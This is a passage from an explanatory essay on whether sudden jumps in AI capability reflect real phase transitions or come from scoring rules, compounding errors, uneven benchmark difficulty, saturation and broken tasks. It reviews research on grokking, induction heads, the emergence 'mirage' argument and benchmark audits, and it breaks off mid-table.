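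Their first example is a network with one hidden layer. It learns from a teacher whose output is a simple linear function of the inputs plus a cubic correction. The order parameter is the overlap between a hidden neuron's weights and the direction of the teacher's weights. The control parameter combines several settings into one number,

u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden neurons, σ² the noise in training and σₐ² the scale of the output weights.

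Below a critical u of about 30, every neuron's overlap with the teacher fluctuates around zero. At the critical value, overlaps near +1 and −1 become as favourable as those near zero, and some neurons move to them while others stay near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to water droplets in vapour. With more data, all neurons align with the teacher.

To test the theory, they trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. They started with 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples and increased all three together, adjusting the noise and output weights so that u kept its meaning. As the networks grew, a sharp change developed near σ² = 0.18, where the network starts to learn the cubic correction. The distribution of overlaps also moved closer to the prediction, with a share of neurons near the teacher's direction.

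This is much stronger evidence of a phase transition than a steep training curve, because the experiment tested whether the change sharpens with size and whether two states coexist within a network. It did not raise and lower the noise to test for hysteresis, or check whether the curves for different sizes collapse onto one another.

The link to grokking is looser. The theory replaces sums over individual training examples with averages, which removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on separate experiments with finite datasets to show the gap. The theory also does not predict how long a network will take to generalise.

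Their second example, modular addition, shows that a first-order transition can happen inside a network without a jump in its score. For addition modulo 401, they calculated that the mixed phase begins when the noise falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, the network's error shrinks by about 30%. Individual neurons move between two distinct states, but the output changes gradually as the balance between the states shifts.

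### Getting stuck in the old state

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) proposed that the delay occurs because the network gets trapped in an old state after a better one has become available, like very pure water that stays liquid below 0 °C. Their control parameter is the strength of L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squares of the weights. Their network has only 170 parameters, and its output is a linear function of its inputs. It has two features to learn, and the theory predicts a separate first-order transition for each.

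The same network, trained at the same settings, learned at different speeds from different starting points. From random weights, it learned both features in about 10 epochs. From a state that contained one feature, it stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the second. From a state with neither, it needed more than 10,000 epochs.

The starting state thus made a very large difference under identical conditions, which is good evidence of hysteresis. Ersoy and Wiesner also tested a prediction about how long the network takes to escape from one state to the other. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise can push the network over the barrier between the states, as heat does in a chemical reaction. The logarithm of the escape time should then rise linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate (the size of each step).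 They varied the learning rate at one batch size, and a straight line accounted for 99.1% of the variation in their measurements.

This evidence is limited because the researchers deliberately put the network in the trap. When training started from random weights, as it ordinarily does, there was no delay at these settings. They did reproduce a late fall in test error with only 25 training examples, but again started from a trapped state. Their experiment shows that a trap of this kind can cause grokking-like delays, but not that it caused the delays in the transformers. They also did not vary the network's size to see whether the transition sharpened.

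Researchers still disagree about whether there is a barrier in grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner report that Zhang and colleagues challenged the earlier account by Rubin's group, found no entropy barrier and proposed that the network relaxes slowly, as glass does. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms that look alike.

### Induction heads

Grokking mostly occurs in small networks that see a small dataset many times. Induction heads are more relevant to language models because they form during ordinary training on text. An induction head is an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains an unusual name such as "Vera Quill" and later the word "Vera" again, an induction head makes "Quill" more likely to come next. It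 relies on a head in an earlier layer that gives each token information about the one before it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. A model that uses context well has a lower loss on the later token.

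In every model with more than one layer, this ability rose abruptly at around 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, the difference in loss grew from less than 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) to about 0.4. The later token's typical advantage in probability therefore grew from a factor of less than 1.2 to about 1.5. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall training loss showed a small bump.

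The measure is a continuous score, so pass-or-fail marking cannot explain the change. Olsson and colleagues also tested for a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. They altered the attention layer so that one layer could do the work that normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models, switching off the induction heads at test time greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

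This is convincing evidence of a real, fairly rapid change in what a network does and how it does it, but weaker evidence of a critical point. The result tracks the change against the number of tokens seen so far in a run, and does not show that the change occupies a narrower range in larger models. The individual components also seem to change smoothly. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Singh and others in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp overall change.

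Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal representations, whether or not it is discontinuous. This convention is reasonable for describing training, but it means a paper can report a phase transition without having tested for one in the physicist's sense.

### Recent claims about language models

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* studied a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare with five random seeds. The researchers sampled its writing during training. At around epochs 230–250, the average length of its correctly spelled words began to rise from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the variety of misspelled words peaked before collapsing. The training and validation loss curves stayed smooth.

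The study's main statistic is less informative than it seems. The researchers divided the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the count by its mean. This ratio is near 1 for rare, random events. During training, it fell below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect words, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of reorganisation. But if each word is correct independently with probability p, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. A rising share of correct words is therefore enough to produce both changes, without any collective change of state.

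The study shows a change in the same period of training in all five seeds. However, it used only one architecture, one size and one dataset, and left finite-size scaling and the order of the transition to future work. Its critical point, with training time as the control parameter, is therefore an interpretation of the curves.

Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, instead tested finished models: six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next token is. They treated the tokens in the generated text like the interacting spins in a magnet and calculated an "energy" from the similarity between the tokens' vectors. At a temperature of about 1.2, the output of all six models changed from meaningful text to nonsense.

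Sampling temperature is a genuine control parameter, and the natural measure of system size is the length of the generated text. The experiment generated only texts of 1,024 tokens, so it could not show whether the change would sharpen in longer ones. It also tested how a trained model writes, which has no direct bearing on whether the model generalises.

The paper's second claim, which concerns model size, is more relevant to the debate about frontier AI. Above the critical temperature, the energy fell again in the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but stayed high in those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Sun and Haghighat interpret this as a phase transition at about 7 billion parameters, beyond which a model can detect that its own output is nonsense. Versions of Qwen for mathematics and programming showed a similar pattern.

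The experiment tested no models between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the change could lie anywhere in that range, and a smooth crossover would fit the results equally well. Using model size as the control parameter also raises the same problem as in the 2022 plots of scores against compute. The models' ability to recognise nonsense is inferred from similarities between token vectors, because the experiment did not ask them to judge any text.

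Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, asked whether a smooth average loss could hide sudden changes in particular skills. Their method, POLCA, tracks the loss on each token separately and attributes each change in it to movement of the network's weights along particular directions. It then groups tokens whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

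The first test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying. At most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry, compared with 97% in one of the groups found with POLCA. In a second test, on a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, some groups matched grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

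In the addition model, 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a "hidden breakthrough", meaning one that came after the average loss had levelled off at about 1,000 steps. Ordinary loss curves showed none. However, the formula places a breakthrough wherever a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The 35.5% figure therefore shows that the network was still learning particular skills when the average looked flat, but not how suddenly it learned them. That has to be judged from the individual curves, some of which do change sharply.

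Kangaslahti and colleagues call "phase transitions" a colloquial term for such breakthroughs. They did not test whether the breakthroughs sharpen with size or show coexistence or hysteresis. They also say their method requires saving copies of the network frequently, which may be impractical for larger models.

### From one training run to successive releases

A transition during training does not necessarily cause a jump in performance between two released models. In a training run of 300 billion tokens, induction heads would form within the first 2%. An older model and its successor would both have formed them long before release, so this transition could not explain a difference between their scores.

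A training transition can cause a jump between releases only if the older model finishes training before the transition and the newer one finishes after it. The mechanism learned in the transition must also affect performance on the tasks people use to compare the two models. This is possible in principle. If a developer had released the modular-division network after 50,000 steps and again after a million, users would have seen accuracy rise from near chance to almost perfect.

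Barez and colleagues note, however, that grokking experiments differ from language-model training in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that the experiments' quantitative conclusions carry over. A more direct test would use copies of the newer model saved during training. If its success on the disputed tasks rose at a single point in training, researchers could look for the mechanism that formed then and check whether the older model lacked it.

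## Testing whether the scoring rule makes the jump

The easiest way to check a sharp jump is to rescore the same answers with a different rule. Many benchmarks use an exact-match score, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. A continuous score gives credit for partial progress, such as the number of correct digits or the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If a jump in the exact-match score shrinks to an ordinary increase on a continuous score, the scoring rule produced most of the jump, and a phase transition in the model isn't needed to explain it.

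### How small gains multiply

Suppose a task has k steps, a model gets each one right independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then succeeds with probability pᵏ. If p rises from 0.90 in one model to 0.99 in a newer one, the success rate on a 50-step task rises from about 0.5% to about 60%. A test of single steps would show only the rise from 90% to 99%, but someone who saw only the finished tasks might think the newer model had acquired a new ability.

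The same formula gives the longest task that a model completes half the time. Setting pᵏ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives k ln p = ln 0.5, so

k = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step, p | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Longest task done half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 60% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 693 steps |

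When p is close to 1, k is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but real mistakes tend to cluster. If a model gets every step right on 90% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest, its average step accuracy is 90%. The formula predicts that this model will complete about 0.5% of 50-step tasks, but it completes 90% of them.

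The formula also assumes that a single mistake fails the whole task. If a model finds and repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). At p = 0.90, a model that learned to repair nine mistakes in ten would raise its success rate on the 50-step task from 0.5% to 60% with no gain in first-try accuracy. In that case the jump comes from new behaviour, which would not show up in a score for first attempts.

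### The mirage argument

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this arithmetic to challenge the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues had collected. If the loss per token, L, falls smoothly as models grow, as in the scaling laws, the probability of the right token, exp(−L), rises smoothly. An exact-match score on an answer of k tokens is then roughly exp(−kL), while the expected number of wrong tokens is roughly k[1 − exp(−L)].

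For example, suppose an answer has five tokens and the loss per token halves with each step up in model size, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The exact-match score rises from 0.7% to 8%, 29% and 54%, which looks like an ability appearing, while the average number of wrong tokens falls more steadily, from 3.2 to 2.0, 1.1 and 0.6. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that token errors are not independent, but found that treating them as independent reproduced the shape of the published curves.

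"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring rule makes the jump, using four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, the exact-match score jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, they improved steadily.

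They also generated more test questions, because a low success rate can look like zero on a small test. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% will get nothing right on a 100-question test about 60% of the time. With the extra questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᵏ predicts.

This is good evidence that exact-match scoring exaggerated the arithmetic jumps, but weaker evidence that the underlying progress was smooth. Four data points can't rule out an abrupt change between them, especially when the largest model was 26 times the size of the next one down.

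Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities, so they analysed published BIG-bench results instead. They reasoned that if the abilities belonged to the models, the jumps should appear under any sensible score. But at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the cases in a list that Wei had annotated by hand appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives a mark if the right option has the highest probability. The 92% figure is weaker evidence if BIG-bench used those two scores more often than others, though the benchmark did score many tasks in several ways.

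The screening method can also miss sharp jumps. It divides the full range of a model family's scores by a typical change between neighbouring sizes, and treats a high ratio as a sign of possible emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The last step is a sharp jump, but the ratio is 8.5, below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The survey also reports discontinuities that remain under a different scoring rule, on tasks including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script.

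A more direct check used Google's LaMDA models, whose BIG-bench outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probability the model gave each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). On a two-option question, raising the probability of the right option from 49% to 51% changes the grade from 0 to 1 but the Brier score only from 0.52 to 0.48.

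Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

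The vision experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump in a system that is improving smoothly, but not that one created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, but they did warn that with so many combinations of task, score and model family, some will show a jump by luck. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations.

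### A theorem about thresholds

Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, proved part of this argument as a theorem. Suppose a quantity s between 0 and 1 never falls as models grow, and approaches 1. Suppose also that the benchmark reports 0 while s is below a threshold τ, and 1 once s reaches it. The reported score then jumps from 0 to 1 when s crosses τ, even if s rises in arbitrarily small steps. This follows because a sequence that climbs from 0 to 1 must cross τ somewhere, however small its steps.

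In their numerical example, s = 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the model's scale, and the threshold is 0.9. The reported score jumps when λ goes from 9 to 10, while s rises by only about 0.011.

A companion result covers continuous scoring rules, where small enough steps in s always give small steps in the score. The success rate pᵏ is continuous and its slope is never more than k, so on a 50-step task, a gain of 0.1 percentage points in step accuracy can add at most 5 percentage points to the success rate. If the score rose by more than k times the gain in step accuracy, compounding independent errors cannot fully explain the rise.

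Alpay and Alakkad also looked for the effect in nine trained models. Six of their 23 questions described a rising curve and asked for both the first whole-number scale at which it passes a threshold and the size of its last step. Eight models got none of the six fully right, while Alibaba's Qwen3 14B got them all. Alpay and Alakkad interpreted this as a scoring effect, because the weaker models' marks rose gradually from 0 to 0.5 and 1.0 when each correct number earned partial credit.

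Those marks are out of six, however, and the next model up scored 6, so the score still jumps from at most 17% to 100% even with partial credit. Under Alpay and Alakkad's own test, a break in the continuous score would count against the scoring explanation. But the experiment is too small to settle the matter, and they say it is not evidence for the theorem, which rests on its proof. The nine models also differ in many ways other than ability. Qwen3 models, for instance, can work through a problem at length before answering, which may be why one of them did so much better.

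### How errors build up on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula for the longest task to language models, then tested its assumptions. The test task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

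Of seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. The best, with 32 billion parameters, still fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69, so its accuracy on each turn was falling as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even with an error-free record, and it fell further as they added errors. Very large models mostly avoided the drop when the record was error-free, but they still became less accurate when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

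The result complicates the rescoring test because two models with near-perfect accuracy on the first step can differ greatly by the fiftieth, so a continuous score has to cover the whole task. The reasoning models also behaved differently after an error, which a steady rise in p does not describe.

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, these figures would correspond to step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%. A fivefold lead in task length can thus come from a difference of 0.04 percentage points in step accuracy, which few benchmarks could detect. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on this artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world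 work.

Real tasks rarely divide into countable steps, so Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses time instead. It reanalyses results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on 170 tasks that METR had rated by how long they take people. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable constant. Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The longest task a model completes 80% of the time should therefore be 32% as long as the longest it completes half the time (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%.

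Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that AI agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. In February 2026 he dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. He explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a new analysis of METR's data had convinced him the rate falls during a task. In that analysis, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^[−(t/h)^κ], where h is the task length the model completes half the time. A constant failure rate means κ = 1. The estimates of κ were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

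The value of κ determines how much of a jump compounding can explain. The table shows both versions for an eight-hour task, with h doubling from one model to the next.

| Longest task done half the time, h | Success on an eight-hour task, κ = 1 | Success on an eight-hour task, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 9% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 71% | 63% |

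With a constant failure rate, steady progress takes the model from almost no success to half in three doublings, whereas with a falling rate it already succeeds fairly often before those doublings and improves much more gradually. A jump from near zero on a set of long tasks is therefore harder to attribute to compounding if κ really is about 0.6. Ord's 2025 paper gives a reason for caution, though, because averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty makes the failure rate seem to fall even if it is constant within each task.

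### What partial credit can miss

A continuous score can also mislead, because it may measure something other than the ability in question. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 10,000. The edit distance in digits is one for 10,900 and five for 9,999, although 9,999 is much closer in value. A model could also improve its edit distance by learning to estimate the leading digits, without learning to carry. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that the debate is about what a score means for mastery of the task as well as its mathematical form.

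Others reply that the all-or-nothing result is what matters in practice. Windows on Theory compares the model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher. The athlete's chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle still rises sharply, and only that chance matters to someone who needs to get over it. The post adds that people often don't know how to divide a hard task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it, so they may have no partial score to extrapolate. Slides from Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026) also question whether the abilities people care about are smooth functions of the probability of each token.

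This is a good reason to take jumps in exact-match scores seriously when predicting what a model will be able to do. It doesn't support the claim of a phase transition, because a model can start producing exact matches without undergoing a change of state.

Some abrupt changes still appear on continuous scores, such as the formation of induction heads and grokking within training runs. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of language models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once the general training loss had fallen below a certain value, which is a bend in the curve rather than a sudden break.

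*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes. Intervening on a few attention heads could also bring out an ability early, which ties the rise to a mechanism. But probability is a curved function of loss. If the loss on an answer falls in equal steps from 5 to 1, the probability rises from 0.7% to 1.8%, 5%, 14% and 37%. A true break would remain on any continuous scale that keeps the scores in the same order. A steep rise may flatten out on another scale, so the log-probability is worth checking too.

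*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used the largest loss on any token of the answer as a continuous error score and found that networks differing only in random seed still fell into separate groups. Barez and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps. They think it is still unclear which of the remaining changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

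### Why multiple choice is hard to predict

Multiple-choice questions need separate treatment, because the model's mark depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how the mark is calculated, step by step, for five model families. The calculation starts with the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written, converts this to a probability, and then rescales it so that the probabilities of the listed options add up to 1. The model gets the mark if the right option then has the highest probability.

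For each question, the researchers measured how closely the result at each step of the scoring tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions with log-probabilities. After the rescaling, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the final marks were even less predictable.

Predictability is lost because probability moves between wrong options. On a four-option question, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 is marked correct if it spreads the rest evenly, but incorrect if it puts the other 0.6 on a single wrong option. These shifts do not cancel out when researchers average over many questions. The Brier score, the remedy in the 2023 paper, did not restore predictability, because it also depends on how probability is spread over the wrong options.

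Multiple-choice accuracy could therefore jump with no change in the probability of the right answers. If a newer model assigns less probability to one common type of wrong answer, many questions could change from wrong to right at once. That would be a real improvement, but narrower than the score suggests.

### Running the test

The test needs results from the new model and at least three earlier ones on the same questions, so that we can compare the jump with the earlier pace of progress. The best continuous score depends on the task.

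| Task | Score to ask for |
|---|---|
| Short, fixed answer | Log-probability of the right answer |
| Multiple choice | Log-probability of every option, before rescaling |
| Long task with many steps | Accuracy at each step, and the share of mistakes the model repaired |
| Proof or report | Marks under a scheme written before the test |
| Task with no useful partial result | Success rate on each question over many attempts |

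Developers often withhold token probabilities, and when a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it has just written. In these cases, it is more practical to measure the success rate over repeated attempts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, PassUntil, which measures very low success rates finely enough to predict larger models' results from those of smaller ones. Repeated attempts solve the problem of false zeros, but the measured success rate still includes the effect of compounding.

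If the continuous score rises at its earlier pace while the exact-match score jumps, the scoring rule is enough to explain the jump. Alpay and Alakkad suggest a stricter test, which fits the continuous scores of earlier models, predicts where the exact-match score should jump, and compares this with where it did. If both scores jump, the scoring rule is not the main cause, but the benchmark, the test conditions or a faster trend still could be. If the exact-match score jumps while the continuous score hardly moves, the likely causes are better self-correction, a change in the wrong answers, or a partial score that measures the wrong thing. Reading a sample of the answers should help tell these causes apart.

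Often only success rates are available, but they still allow a rough check. If the success rate is pᵏ, where p is the accuracy per step and k is the number of steps, then −ln(success rate) is k times −ln(p). Dividing one model's −ln(success rate) by the next model's cancels k, so the number of steps does not matter. If errors per step fall at a steady rate, −ln(success rate) should shrink by about the same factor from each model to the next.

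Suppose three models released at equal intervals score 1%, 8% and 60%. Their values of −ln(success) are 4.61, 2.53 and 0.51, which fall by a factor of 1.8 and then by a factor of 4.9. If the value had fallen by a factor of 1.8 again, the third model would have scored about 25%. Compounding on a steady trend accounts for a rise to 25%, and the other 35 points need another explanation.

The estimate is sensitive to very low scores. If the first model had scored 2%, the prediction for the third would be 20%. A score of zero on n questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/n, so a model that scores zero out of 100 could have a true rate of up to about 3%. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are of similar length and difficulty. If they are not, it is better to repeat the calculation separately for short and long tasks.

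## Testing whether the benchmark or the test conditions make the jump

A jump that remains after rescoring may still come from the choice of questions or from the way evaluators ran the test. A steady gain in ability produces a steep rise in score if most questions are about equally hard. The same model can also score very differently with more attempts, more time or better software around it.

### Questions of similar difficulty

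Exam designers use item response theory to separate the ability of the person taking a test from the difficulty of the questions. Its two-parameter model gives the probability of a right answer as

P = 1/(1 + exp[−a(θ − b)]),

which is the logistic function of a(θ − b). Here θ is the ability of the test-taker (in this case an AI model), b is the difficulty of the question, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply success depends on ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, a low value of a gives a flat curve, so even some very able models fail the question.

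Suppose every question on a benchmark has the same difficulty, and a model's ability rises from one unit below that difficulty to one unit above. If a = 1, the score rises from 27% to 73%. If a = 3, it rises from 5% to 95%. The last column below shows a benchmark where a is also 3 but the difficulties are spread evenly from five units below the original difficulty to five units above.

| Ability minus central difficulty | Equal difficulty, a = 1 | Equal difficulty, a = 3 | Spread difficulty, a = 3 |
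|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.01% | 20% |
| −1 | 27% | 5% | 40% |
| +1 | 73% | 95% | 60% |
| +3 | 95% | 99.99% | 80% |

Ability rises by two units from each row to the next. On the spread-out benchmark, each step adds 20 points. On the benchmark with equally hard questions and a = 3, the steps add 5, 90 and 5 points, which looks like a phase transition even though ability grew at a constant rate.

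Rearranging the formula gives a scale without this distortion:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = a(θ − b).

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero at a score of 50%, about −3 at 5% and about +3 at 95%. If the questions are equally hard, equal gains in ability give equal gains in log-odds.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) fitted a straight line to the log-odds of 14 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The odds of success grew about 5.8-fold a year between October 2024 and July 2026. At that rate, a model series that starts at 5% would reach 23%, 64% and 91% after one, two and three years. The score would rise 41 points in the second year even though the odds kept growing at the same rate. However, the fit is fairly loose, and the data mix developers' own results with independent ones.

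The questions in real benchmarks are often unevenly spread in difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks, using a simpler model in which all questions have the same discrimination. In ten benchmarks, the difficulties were far from evenly spread. In eight, at least a tenth of the difficulty range contained no questions. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems, the five widest gaps covered half the range.

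If a benchmark's items cluster at some difficulty levels with gaps between them, steady progress can make the score rise in steps. The score stalls while the model's ability crosses a gap, then climbs quickly through the next cluster. Sun and colleagues also proved that if an improvement is confined to a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, no amount of repeated testing is guaranteed to detect it.

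The item response model shows that steady progress is enough to produce a jump, but it can't prove that progress was steady. Ability has no natural unit, and a single number cannot describe an AI model that has improved at algebra but not at geometry.

### Floors, saturation and faulty questions

Improvements in a model barely change its score at the flat ends of the logistic curve. At the lower end, called the floor, the model scores near zero, or near chance on multiple-choice questions. At the upper end, called saturation, it already scores near the highest attainable mark.

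Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with four options per question. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% just by answering correctly.

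Log-odds can account for both limits. If guessing gives a score g and faulty questions cap the score at c, the adjusted log-odds are ln[(p − g)/(c − p)], where p is the observed score. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU, 3.8 points above GPT-4, a gain of 0.37 in ordinary log-odds. With g = 25% and c = 93.5%, the adjusted gain is 0.83. When p is close to c, a few more or fewer faulty questions would change the result a lot.

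Saturation can therefore hide a real jump. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found that the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on a test of scientific reasoning. Amin also cites evidence from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) that half of all active benchmarks no longer separate the leading models.

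METR's estimates of the longest task a model can complete half the time have a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, leaving few that could put an upper limit on its ability. Lee reports a central estimate of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the true gain over its predecessor could have been negligible or enormous.

Faulty tasks can also create jumps. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, and found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks. One task required the agent to leave a database file unchanged down to the last byte, but the instructions did not mention this. After repairing the tasks, they retested 19 combinations of model and agent software, and scores moved by up to 12 points. On five tasks, success rates rose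 from at most 15% to over 50% because the old tests had rejected valid solutions.

The repairs helped strong models more than weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, climbed three places, while the two weakest entries lost ground. If a chart shows an older model on version 2.0 and a newer one on version 2.1, part of the apparent progress comes from the repairs. The benchmark has kept changing. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has new time and memory limits, repaired tasks and no saturated tasks.

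A recommended coding benchmark can quickly prove unreliable. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro because test material from SWE-bench Verified had increasingly leaked into training data. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

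Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict. In one, the instructions specified a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two. Other tasks had tests that were too lenient and passed incomplete work. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 of the 80 points came from broken tasks. Faulty tasks alone can't explain a rise this large, but they make its exact size unreliable.

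### Opposite trends that cancel

An average can also stay flat while performance on different questions moves in opposite directions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) tested 56 language models on MMLU and divided the benchmark's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. It scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to the correct option relative to the other options listed.

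As training compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. The overall score hardly moved while one group improved and the other got worse, then climbed steeply once both were improving. In the made-up example below, the average seems to reach a threshold at the third model, but neither group of questions has one there.

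| Model, from smallest to largest | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
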